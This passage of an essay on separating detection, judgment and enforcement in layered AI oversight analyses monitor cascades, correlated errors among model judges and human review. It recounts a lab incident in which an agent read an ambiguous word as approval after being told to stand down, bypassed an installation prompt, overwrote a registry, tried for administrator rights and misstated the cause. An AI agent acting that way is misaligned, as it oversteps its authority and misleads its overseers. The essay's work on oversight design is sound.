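# Separating Diagnosis, Adjudication and Enforcement in the Layered Oversight of AI Systems

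## What are diagnosis, adjudication and enforcement, and what does it mean to separate them?

Overseeing AI systems means watching what they do, judging whether it is acceptable and stepping in when it is not. This is hardest with agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as producing text. An organisation that runs agents can use layered oversight, which combines several kinds of check that cover different things and can correct one another. For example, an automated monitor may read every command, a specialised model may re-examine the unusual ones, auditors may review the records months later, and a person may make the final decision.

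However many checks an oversight system has, somebody must find out what happened (diagnosis), decide what it amounts to (adjudication) and act on the decision (enforcement). *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents through public rules and sanctions, gives almost the same list of what an institution must do to change how agents behave: detect deviations, evaluate the evidence to determine whether a violation occurred, and impose sanctions. One program can do all three in under a second. People argued about whether one party should hold all three functions long before software existed, mostly with governments and bookkeepers in mind.

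### A coding agent copies a customer table

In an invented case, a company that sells software by subscription gives a coding agent the small task of fixing the date format on its invoices. The agent still has a database credential from earlier work. A dozen made-up test rows would have been enough for the task, but partway through, the agent copies the whole customer table, 40,000 rows of names, email addresses and billing addresses, into its working folder.

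In the first version of the story, the company gives a single monitor broad powers over the agent. The monitor compares the command with the task description, scores it as probable data theft and revokes the agent's database credential. The log records only "violation, access revoked", and the invoice fix stalls. An engineer who wants to know whether the command was really a violation finds that nobody considered the question, because a score above the threshold was treated as both the finding and the verdict, and it triggered the penalty automatically.

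In the second version, the monitor cannot revoke anything. It receives the same stream of commands and assesses only whether this command is out of place and how likely it is that something is wrong. It then passes on a finding that contains the command, the time, the number of rows, the text of the task, an estimated 85% probability that the task did not need the table, and a note that the monitor cannot detect whether the file has left the machine.

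The finding goes to a reviewer in the company's data protection team. She works from a written rule that agents may read only the personal data their task requires, and she asks the engineer who set the task for his account. He says he never wanted real records. She decides that the copying broke the rule, that the copy should be deleted, and that the agent should lose access to that one table for thirty days but keep access to the rest of the database. She passes on her decision with the rule, her reasons, the response and its duration. She cannot carry it out herself because she has no administrator account.

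An access administrator receives the decision. Without reopening the case, he checks that the order comes from someone entitled to give it and that the company's rules allow this kind of response. He would send back an order to shut down every agent in the building. After these checks, he removes the permission, deletes the file and returns a timestamped confirmation.

The case would be different if the engineer produced a ticket in which he had told the agent to test against the real table, with the data protection team's approval, because the bug appears only with certain old foreign addresses. The monitor, which never saw the ticket, would still be right that the agent copied 40,000 rows and that nothing in the task description called for it. But there would be no violation. A system that uses a single step for both the finding and the verdict cannot record that the finding was sound and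 the verdict was "no case to answer".

The second version is slower, so a table can be sent outside the organization while the reviewer is away. One remedy is a provisional hold, a reversible stop that takes effect before adjudication and lapses unless someone else confirms it.

### The functions, defined

Diagnosis is finding out what happened and how likely it is that something is wrong. It produces a finding with evidence but does not directly lead to a penalty. Adjudication is deciding under a stated rule whether the finding is a violation and what response it warrants, after hearing the other side if there is one. Enforcement is carrying out that response, such as a restriction, a suspension or a fine. Separating these functions means giving them to different parties, none of whom can do the others' work alone.

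Most of the difficulty is in those last few words. The administrator in the second story can use his account to revoke anyone's access at any time. Only a company rule, and perhaps the knowledge that somebody reads the logs, makes him wait for the reviewer. So the story as told separates diagnosis from the other two functions rather well, but it separates enforcement from adjudication only by a rule that the administrator could break. The company could enforce that separation by having the access system refuse any change without the reviewer's signature.

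Other writers divide the same work differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring is diagnosis, and intervening is enforcement. Assessing risk involves both diagnosis, when people estimate how likely a harm is, and part of adjudication, when they compare that estimate with a standard of what is tolerable.

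Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. Control is operational and acts before or during operation, while oversight works after the fact or at the level of policy and governance. By these definitions, the instant revocation in the first story is control and the reviewer's later ruling is oversight, though people commonly call both oversight. The distinction shows that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs some control to act through. A company with excellent diagnosis and careful adjudication still can't stop a data leak if nobody can withdraw the credential.

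### Layers and functions are different divisions

A layer is a source of evidence, whereas a function (diagnosis, adjudication or enforcement) is a power. The two are easy to confuse because the same object, such as a monitor, usually appears in both lists. Each of the five layers could contribute evidence to the case of the copied table.

| Layer | What it is | What it could add to the case |
|---|---|---|
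| Local monitor | An automated check beside one AI system that sees its individual actions or outputs as they occur | The copy command, the row count, the task description |
| Domain model | A model specialised in one field, such as biology or payments, that judges whether flagged conduct is abnormal or dangerous there | An estimate of how often invoice fixes involve reading customer records at all |
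| External evidence | Evidence that the overseen system did not produce and cannot alter | The database host's own access log; a complaint from a customer who has started to receive spam |
| Audit | A periodic examination, by someone independent of the daily work, of records, controls and the monitors themselves | The discovery, three months later, that the agent should have lost its credential long before |
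| Human judgement | A person's reading of the case, including things that no log contains | The engineer's recollection of what he asked for, and the reviewer's sense of whether it holds up |

The table does not determine who may diagnose, adjudicate or enforce. The local monitor held all three powers in the first story and only one in the second, although it could see the same evidence both times. A customer's complaint is a layer with none of these powers. An auditor normally diagnoses, but one who can also withdraw a certificate has some power to enforce. People appear twice because a person can supply evidence and can also hold any of the three powers.

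Adding layers therefore does not by itself separate the functions. A company could install all five layers and still send every result to one head of security, who judges each case and revokes access herself. The functions can also be separated without layered oversight. In the second story, three holders carry out the functions, but apart from the engineer's account, the monitor is the only source of evidence. If the monitor had missed the copy command, the reviewer and the administrator would have had nothing to do.

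Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI tool to read scans, where both patterns occur. When the tool misreads one patient's scan, a radiologist notices, concludes that the error puts the patient at risk, decides to override the tool and changes the report. One person does everything, and a committee would be hard to justify. Over a longer period, several people divide the work. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors, a radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The framework's "layers" (real-time, systemic and compliance) are whole loops of monitoring and intervening that run at different speeds and with different remits, rather than sources of evidence. Gaube and colleagues also state that the people in their diagrams are roles and that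 one individual may fill several, so a diagram with separate roles does not guarantee that different people fill them.

### Separation of powers

The older of the two traditions behind this separation is constitutional. In *The Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison asked how a government could keep its departments separate in practice once a written division of powers had proved inadequate. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, though the internal evidence favours Madison.) He proposed designing the departments so that they would keep each other within their proper roles. Each should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on the others for their pay. If judges or the executive relied on the legislature for their salaries,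 he wrote, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal".

He accepted some exceptions to strict separation. Judges need unusual qualifications, so it may be wise to let another department choose them, and he thought their permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. This suggests a rough test for the reviewer in the data protection team. Whether the head of engineering can dismiss her or cut her budget after a ruling he dislikes matters more than the fact that he hired her.

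Madison did not think independence was enough either. Each office also needed the means and the personal motive to resist encroachment by the others. The analogy with software is strained here because a monitor has no salary or ambition to give it such a motive. The nearest practical equivalent is probably to ask who can retrain the monitor, change its threshold or switch it off. If the team that builds the coding agent can do all three, the monitor depends on that team about as much as an official can depend on whoever pays their salary.

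Madison saw the same policy across human affairs, "private as well as public", and most plainly in the way organisations arrange subordinate offices so that each can check another.

### Separation of duty

Bookkeepers have long followed a similar rule in private business. The clerk who orders goods should not also approve the payment, because a clerk with both powers can approve payments to an invented supplier. Computer security adopted the rule as "separation of duty". *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) traces its technical history to Clark and Wilson's 1987 work and later work by others, and says the principle requires sensitive tasks to involve several distinct participants.

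Saltzer and Schroeder describe an older, closely related principle, separation of privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and credit the observation to R. Needham in 1973. In a passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), they argue that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. The owner can give the keys to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Since programs can hold keys, the principle does not require every holder to be human, as long as the keys are held separately.

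A two-key lock requires several holders for one act, while separation of functions gives each holder a different job, with its own question to answer. The signature requirement for the access administrator combines the two ideas, because he and the reviewer do different jobs and the revocation needs both of them.

Control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the present-day rule for computer systems. An organisation first identifies and documents the duties that different individuals should hold. It then defines access rights in its systems to support that division, which limits what each person can do. NIST gives the purpose as reducing abuse of authorised privileges and the risk of malevolent activity *without collusion*, so two people who conspire can still do whatever one could have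 done before their duties were divided. NIST also asks that the staff who administer access control do not administer audit as well. In the company with the copied table, the administrator who can revoke credentials should therefore have no power over the log that records his revocations. Organisations also have to look at all their systems together, because a breach of the rule can span several. The reviewer may lack an administrator account on the database but have one on the server that holds the backups.

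### When separate names are not separate powers

A company can separate functions organisationally, by giving them to people or teams with different reporting lines, or technically, by using credentials and signatures that prevent the holder of one function from performing another. A statute or contract can also separate them legally, by giving a function to someone the company cannot overrule, such as a regulator or a court. Each kind of separation can fail even when the others appear intact. Two teams with separate charters may answer to one executive who wants the product shipped. Two credentials provide little separation if the same administrator can issue himself both. A regulator with full legal independence may still have to rely on logs that the company chose to keep.

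Splitting the software into parts is even weaker evidence that the functions are separate. Pierucci and colleagues name adjudication as a separate capability, then propose a minimal design with a "Governance Engine" made of two components. An Oracle compares the agents' action logs and messages with a manifest, a machine-readable list of rules, and a Controller imposes the sanctions. When a trigger condition in the rules is met, the agent automatically moves to a more restricted status, so the Controller has nothing to decide. The design also has no step for hearing the other side. Most of the adjudication took place earlier, when somebody wrote the manifest.

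That can be a reasonable choice. Anyone can inspect a public manifest, unlike the private threshold in the first story, and some rules are plain enough to apply mechanically. But the engineer's ticket about old foreign addresses would matter only if whoever wrote the manifest had foreseen tickets like it. Whether the Oracle and the Controller are separate powers depends on facts the diagram doesn't show, chiefly who can alter each of them and whether either can impose the sanction without the other. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of gap in coding agents already in use, where roles, permission settings and review steps may not match how authority works in practice.

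The number of holders also depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality controller at the end who rejects faulty goods. This can be drawn as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system that includes a person. They treat this as a choice for management that affects how the line runs. The monitor, the reviewer and the administrator can also be described in either way. The company's staff see three holders with different jobs, while a customer whose address was in the table sees one company investigating itself. Reorganising the company won't change what the customer sees unless somebody outside it takes over at least one of the functions.

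## What can each layer of oversight see, and how should their findings be combined?

In the case of the copied table, the local monitor read the agent's command within a second but did not see the ticket that might have justified it. An auditor might have found the ticket three months later. Every layer has gaps, and adding another helps to the extent that its gaps are different. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because two checks that look quite different on an organisation chart can still fail on the same cases.

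### What each layer sees, and who can spoil its evidence

The main argument for having software review actions first is that a local monitor is often the only layer quick enough to judge an action before it takes effect. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that conventional ways of supervising someone who acts on your behalf may not work for AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

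How much the monitor can conclude depends on its access to the agent. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the model's internal activations, the raw reasoning it writes before answering, a processed summary of that reasoning, and the explanation that users see. Each step away from the activations can lose information. For example, a provider's summary may leave out hedging and backtracking that would have revealed the model's uncertainty, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

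Even with full access to the agent, a local monitor misses whatever happens elsewhere, such as an approval given over the phone. It also tends to miss harm done through twenty commands that each look ordinary. Much of its input comes from the agent itself, which writes the commands, the file names and the comments explaining them, so the agent can distort the evidence. The people who run the system can do this more simply, by leaving a tool unlogged.

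A domain model gets fewer cases and can spend seconds or minutes on each. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a cascade of this kind for biology. A fast classifier decides only whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the answer in a taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. People later review cases that the automated checks have flagged. The fast classifier only has to recognise a topic, so it can send many harmless conversations to the reasoning model. But a dangerous exchange that the classifier fails to recognise as biology never reaches the reasoning model.

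The slower check also has weaknesses. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, describes two ways to detect unsupported answers. One is to generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. This needs no reference material, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes confidently every time. The other is to compare the answer with a trusted reference. For example, if a clinical guideline supports three of the four claims in an answer and the deployment requires 85% support, the answer goes to a reviewer. But anyone who can edit the guideline can alter the results without changing either model.

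External evidence is usually slower to arrive. The database host's log may be available within minutes, but a customer's complaint about spam takes weeks, and a measured outcome such as a rise in fraud can take longer. Its advantage is that the agent cannot rewrite it, though other people can still corrupt it. A competitor can invent complaints, and a company that dislikes the complaints it receives can stop forwarding them to investigators. This layer also misses harm that nobody outside notices, or that victims notice but cannot trace to its source.

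The label "external" also needs checking in each case. A log on a machine where the agent has an administrator account is only as trustworthy as the agent.

An audit covers things the other layers rely on but don't check, including whether the local monitor was running and who last changed its settings. It comes weeks or months after the event and usually relies on samples. It misses what nobody recorded, and the managers who keep the records and agree the scope with the auditor can steer it away from problems.

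Human judgement is the most flexible of the five layers. A person can phone the engineer to ask what he meant, and can recognise a kind of harm that no rule covers. But she needs minutes or hours per case, and she often works from a summary written by a monitor or the agent itself, so whoever controls the summary has considerable control over her conclusion.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

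Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. The local monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 9.5 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so only 0.19% of its alarms are true. If each alarm takes a person ten minutes to review, the company needs more than a hundred full-time reviewers, who will spend almost all their time on harmless actions.

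A domain model then re-examines every alarm. It confirms 90% of the true ones and wrongly passes on 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 8.6 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 7.9% of the remaining alarms are true. Two or three reviewers can handle this many, and they will see a real case several times a day.

The 2% figure assumes that the domain model and the local monitor make different mistakes. Suppose instead that a harmless routine, such as a backup job that looks like data theft, causes both to make the same mistake, and that the domain model passes on 40% of the false alarms. Then 2,000 false alarms remain, only 0.4% of the alarms passed on are true, and the company needs about forty reviewers again. The domain model may still be excellent on a random sample of actions even though it is poor on the ones that reach it.

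Before any alarm, the odds that an action is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. Each layer that raises an alarm multiplies those odds by the rate at which it flags harmful actions divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones.

$$\text{odds after both} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{monitor flags} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{monitor flags} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{model confirms} \mid \text{harmful, flagged})}{P(\text{model confirms} \mid \text{harmless, flagged})}$$

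The local monitor's ratio is 95/0.5, or 190. The domain model's is 90/2, or 45, when its errors are independent, and 90/40, or 2.25, when they are correlated. The domain model's ratio must be measured on cases that the local monitor has already flagged, and this condition causes most of the difficulty. A developer who uses a general test set instead gets the wrong number and will probably overestimate what the layer adds.

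Misses also add up in a cascade. On average, the local monitor lets through half a harmful action a day, and the domain model dismisses nearly one more. The company could instead have the domain model read all million actions and investigate whatever either check flags. If their misses were independent, the two checks together would overlook one harmful action every twenty days. But if the domain model wrongly flagged 2% of actions, it would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day. A cascade therefore makes sense when reviewers' time is scarce, and parallel checks suit the few kinds of action where a single miss would be intolerable.

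It is also hard to measure how much both checks miss. The 995,000 unflagged actions contain an average of 0.5 harmful actions, so an auditor who samples 1,000 of them at random has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one. She learns far more by planting known harmful actions, although she then learns only about the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

### When the checks make the same mistakes

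If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of yes-or-no cases even if their errors are independent. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of independence, and the cases where both models are wrong are more informative.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. In another collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. A buyer who chooses the two best models on the market as monitor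 and second opinion may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

The same pattern appears in a specialised field, Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which get a question wrong select the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

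How many opinions does a panel really contain? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics, in which $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation $\bar{\phi}$ are worth

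$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. As $k$ grows, the value approaches $1/\bar{\phi}$, here about 2.6, so no number of further judges of this kind would supply a third independent vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same sort of ceiling for any panel whose members' errors remain positively and equally correlated.

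The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Human annotators disagree about many of the sentences, but ambiguity alone does not explain the judges' errors. Even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Using judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all models from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

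A bigger panel does not solve this problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges still supplied only about two effective votes on right-or-wrong errors. When they replaced at most two members of small panels made up of the most accurate models, a measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25 to 56% and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A panel gains more from a somewhat weaker model that makes different errors than from a strong model that duplicates another member.

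These tasks are all exam-like, with fixed sets of answers, so a correlation of 0.39 on sentence pairs may not carry over to shell commands or bank transfers. I expect its direction to carry over more reliably than its size, because the pattern appears across such different tasks, but a company that relies on two monitors would still need to measure their overlap on its own flagged cases.

Similarity also matters when one model judges another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen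 model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice test. Across 130 models, the researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Kim and colleagues explain how this can arise without anything like loyalty. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as right, and it marks down a better model for giving the correct one. By the same reasoning, a monitor weaker than the agent it watches could accept errors they share and raise alarms when the agent is right.

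Giving a panel more evidence doesn't necessarily make its judgments reliable. Li and colleagues, who distinguished the four levels of access, also tested a jury of three OpenAI models on analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. Human reviewers had marked 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the jury marked only four of those incorrect. One analysis claimed that a null character hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which is false because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Under stricter instructions, which required the jurors to quote evidence from the code, the jury made the opposite error and marked almost none of the analyses correct.

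This suggests treating agreement and disagreement between monitors differently. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and on 63.1% of the rest. Disagreement is therefore a useful reason to send a case to a person, and it is easy to detect. Agreement is weak evidence, and three findings that all rest on one log should count as roughly one. If the local monitor and the domain model both think an agent has sent a file outside the company, the network provider's record will usually do more to settle the question than a third model could.

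### An oversight agent finds the package and misses the directories

An incident at a university laboratory in Cincinnati shows what an overseer built on a different model can contribute. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes the six-agent system involved. The primary agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled daily operations, with unrestricted command-line access. An oversight agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its work.

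The head of the laboratory had asked both agents about a software tool. The primary agent recommended installing it at once, the oversight agent objected, and the head agreed to wait. The oversight agent then instructed the primary agent in writing to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged the instruction. Six hours later the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. He then wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking". The primary agent took this as approval and began installing the tool.

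When an interactive prompt stopped the installation, the agent repeated the command with an option that skips the prompt. This added 107 directories of "skills", or add-on abilities, and overwrote the registry that listed the 17 original ones. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried to use administrator rights, which the system refused. The head noticed twelve minutes after the exchange began and told it to stop.

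About eighteen hours after the incident, the oversight agent found the machine-wide package during a routine review and removed it. Because that review looked at installed packages, the agent did not find the 107 directories or the damaged registry. Days later, a forensic review of the files themselves uncovered both.

Cuadros and Maiga credit the partial success to three kinds of independence. The overseer used a different base model, had not read the thread that preceded the installation, and worked later rather than in the same conversation. They also note that it read raw data instead of the primary agent's summaries. Reading the raw data seems important because the primary agent, unprompted, attributed the process's failure to a missing dependency, but under structured questioning it described something much closer to a policy breach.

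One incident cannot show which of these properties allowed the overseer to spot the tool. The overseer had also argued against this tool before, which may have given it an unusual advantage. And Cuadros built and ran the system, took part in the incident and then analysed it, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Still, the case fits the experiments fairly well. Using a different developer's model is a modest gain by itself, while separate context and data give an overseer information that another vote on the same transcript cannot. The case also shows that independence doesn't help with places nobody looks, since two unrelated reviewers who check only the list of packages will both miss a problem in the registry.

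The laboratory had no local monitor on the command line, and the quickest layer of oversight in this incident was a person who happened to be reading along.

### What a person's approval is worth

People are often the last layer of oversight, and many designs treat their approval as conclusive. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature regularly refers to human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Human reviewers make errors, as every other check does, and their errors can correlate with the monitor's.

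This usually happens through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without examining it. A reviewer who sees "probable data theft, 97%" before she opens the file is no longer an independent source. If she confirms every alarm that reaches her, true or false, her ratio in the earlier calculation is 1, so her confirmation doesn't change the odds even though the record now contains a human signature.

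People who judge separately seem to bring something that models lack. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5, though this estimate is rough because it treats annotators as interchangeable. In the study of security analyses, two people agreed with each other moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the AI jury's agreement with either was about 0.15. But these people worked through the cases themselves, rather than being shown a score and asked to click a response.

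Ordinary oversight work is less favourable. Gaube and colleagues point out that it often involves long periods of passive watching, for which people are poorly suited, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of whatever the system produces. The low base rate of real problems makes this worse. A reviewer who dismissed all 5,009 alarms in the raw queue without reading them would be right 99.8% of the time but would catch no real problems.

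Approval rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve more than nine in ten of the permission prompts they see. People may have stopped reading the prompts, or most of the requests may be fine, as many surely are. A careful user with a well-behaved agent would have a high approval rate, but so would a careless user with any agent. To tell them apart, somebody has to insert requests that a careful person would refuse and count how many the user approves.

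Whether a review is substantive depends on conditions that an organisation can check in advance. For monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the relevant information, can notice it and can interpret it correctly. For intervening, they ask whether she is able to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. A failure at any point can make the rest useless. For example, a reviewer with full authority can confidently make the wrong decision if she is given a misleading summary.

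In the company with the copied table, a poor review process would give the data protection reviewer a one-line description, a red score and two buttons. A better one would give her the command, the text of the task and the database host's own log, with enough time to telephone the engineer. She would write down her own interpretation before seeing the monitor's probability. This would take perhaps ten minutes a case, which is feasible for 109 alarms a day but not for 5,009. The quality of human review therefore depends heavily on how well the automated layers beneath it filter the alarms.

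The data protection reviewer's decision must also take effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene and responsibility that can be traced to a person. In its example of a diagnostic tool, a doctor who disputes the machine's conclusion must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. The reviewer likewise needs to know that the access administrator will act on a valid decision, including a decision to leave the agent alone.

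Adding a second reviewer because the first seems unreliable can give both a reason to check less carefully. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. The second reviewer may relax if she can see that a colleague has already approved the case, and the first may relax if he knows that someone will check after him. Two reviewers come much closer to providing two checks when they work from the original evidence and record their views separately.

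## Why should the monitor that finds a violation not also judge and punish it?

Careful human review takes ten minutes a case, while a monitor that scores a command as probable theft can revoke the credential at once. People who object to that shortcut usually worry that an accuser will confirm their own accusation, that a setting suited to finding problems is unsuited to condemning anyone, or that a single overseer is too tempting to corrupt. All three worries come from courts, agencies and factories, and they do not all apply to software in the same way.

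### Accusers who hear their own cases

The US Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer law. Its commissioners vote on whether to bring a complaint, an administrative judge inside the agency tries the case, and the commissioners then hear any appeal. In 2015 Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, pointed out that over almost twenty years the Commission had sided with its own staff in every such appeal, reversing the judge whenever the ruling had gone against them.

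Part of this record has an innocent explanation, since commissioners who approve only strong complaints should win most of them. That explanation is weaker for cases where a judge had heard the witnesses and found no violation, although the commissioners may have disagreed with him about the law rather than the facts. The record is consistent with accusers confirming their own accusations, but it can't prove that they do, because nobody has an independent count of how many complaints were sound.

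A monitor that judges its own alarm will usually repeat its first judgement, because a program given the same command and task description twice tends to return much the same score for the same reasons. This differs from the commissioner's problem, since a monitor has no reputation to protect. In the earlier calculation of odds, a second check that always confirms the first has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability unchanged. The monitor also still lacks the engineer's ticket. A company that wants a real second judgement has to provide evidence the monitor never had, and preferably have a different model or a person read it.

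### One threshold for two jobs

The monitor that reads a million actions a day catches, on average, 9.5 of the ten harmful ones and raises 5,000 false alarms. That is quite good for deciding which actions to review. But if every alarm also suspended an agent, the company would wrongly suspend agents 5,000 times a day.

Suppose the company raises the threshold, so that the monitor produces one false alarm a day but catches only four harmful actions. Four in five suspensions are now correct, but six harmful actions a day go unreviewed. No single threshold gives both a wide search and a reliable verdict. How high to set the threshold for each depends on how much harm false alarms and missed violations do.

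This argument supports having two thresholds, but one program could apply both. Two further reasons support separating the monitor from the judge. First, a stricter threshold is more reliable because it discards cases, whereas a judge who gathers new evidence can convict rarely without narrowing the search. Second, whoever controls both thresholds can quietly use the lower one in place of the higher when the queue gets long.

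For almost two years, Michigan's unemployment agency used the same program to detect possible fraud and to rule on it. The program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), was switched on in October 2013 and compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported. A mismatch triggered a questionnaire, often sent to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the program issued a finding of fraud. The claimant then owed the benefits, interest and a penalty of up to four times the benefits, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

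The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. The program had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. (A smaller, earlier review had produced the often-quoted error rate of 93%.) An employee had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. In 2019 a federal appeals court let claimants pursue due process claims against officials, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state itself for damages. The state settled for $20 million.

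A detector with an 85% error rate can still be useful for finding cases to investigate. If 15% of its flags were right, an investigator who followed up seven of them would find about one real case, which many fraud teams would be glad of. By comparison, the monitor in the earlier example is right once in about 500 alarms. Most of the injustice in Michigan came from treating flags as proof of fraud and a failure to respond as an admission of guilt.

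Employees who reviewed the program's findings were still wrong 44% of the time. They may have received harder or easier cases than the program handled alone, so we can't attribute the drop from 85% to human review. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information. An employee who sees only the program's file has formal authority but little real authority. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the US agency that advises on administrative procedure, warns that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". In two of his examples, software has the more modest role of suggesting where to look. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses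 machine learning to pick out suspicious filings, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using it to choose which facilities to inspect.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also merged these functions, and its evidence was more flawed. From 2015 to 2019, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would have correctly reported no income in the second half. Averaging assigned them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, which created a false debt. The recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

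An error rate is less informative here because every debt based on averaging alone had the same legal defect. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

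Having a separate judge did not stop Robodebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. When Carney's term ended later that year, the government did not renew it. His rulings corrected a handful of debts, but the program went on to issue thousands more. A judge of automated findings needs a way to stop a faulty method as well as correct individual findings.

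MiDAS and Robodebt made decisions about people who had rent to pay and a right to be heard. An AI agent that wrongly loses access to a table suffers no comparable injury, though the mistake may cause minor harm to the engineer waiting for the invoice fix, or serious harm to a business whose agents handle its payments. A company can therefore tolerate more false penalties against agents than a state can against claimants. The arithmetic of rare violations still applies to agents, and silence is still worthless as evidence, because an agent that gives no explanation may have had no channel to give one.

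### What a bribe is worth

The third argument is about corruption, and economists have worked it out in some detail. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal article 1986) models an organisation with three levels. An agent at the bottom does the work and chooses how much effort to make. A supervisor in the middle produces nothing but learns something about that effort. A principal at the top, such as an owner, sets the rewards but sees only the supervisor's report and perhaps some outcome.

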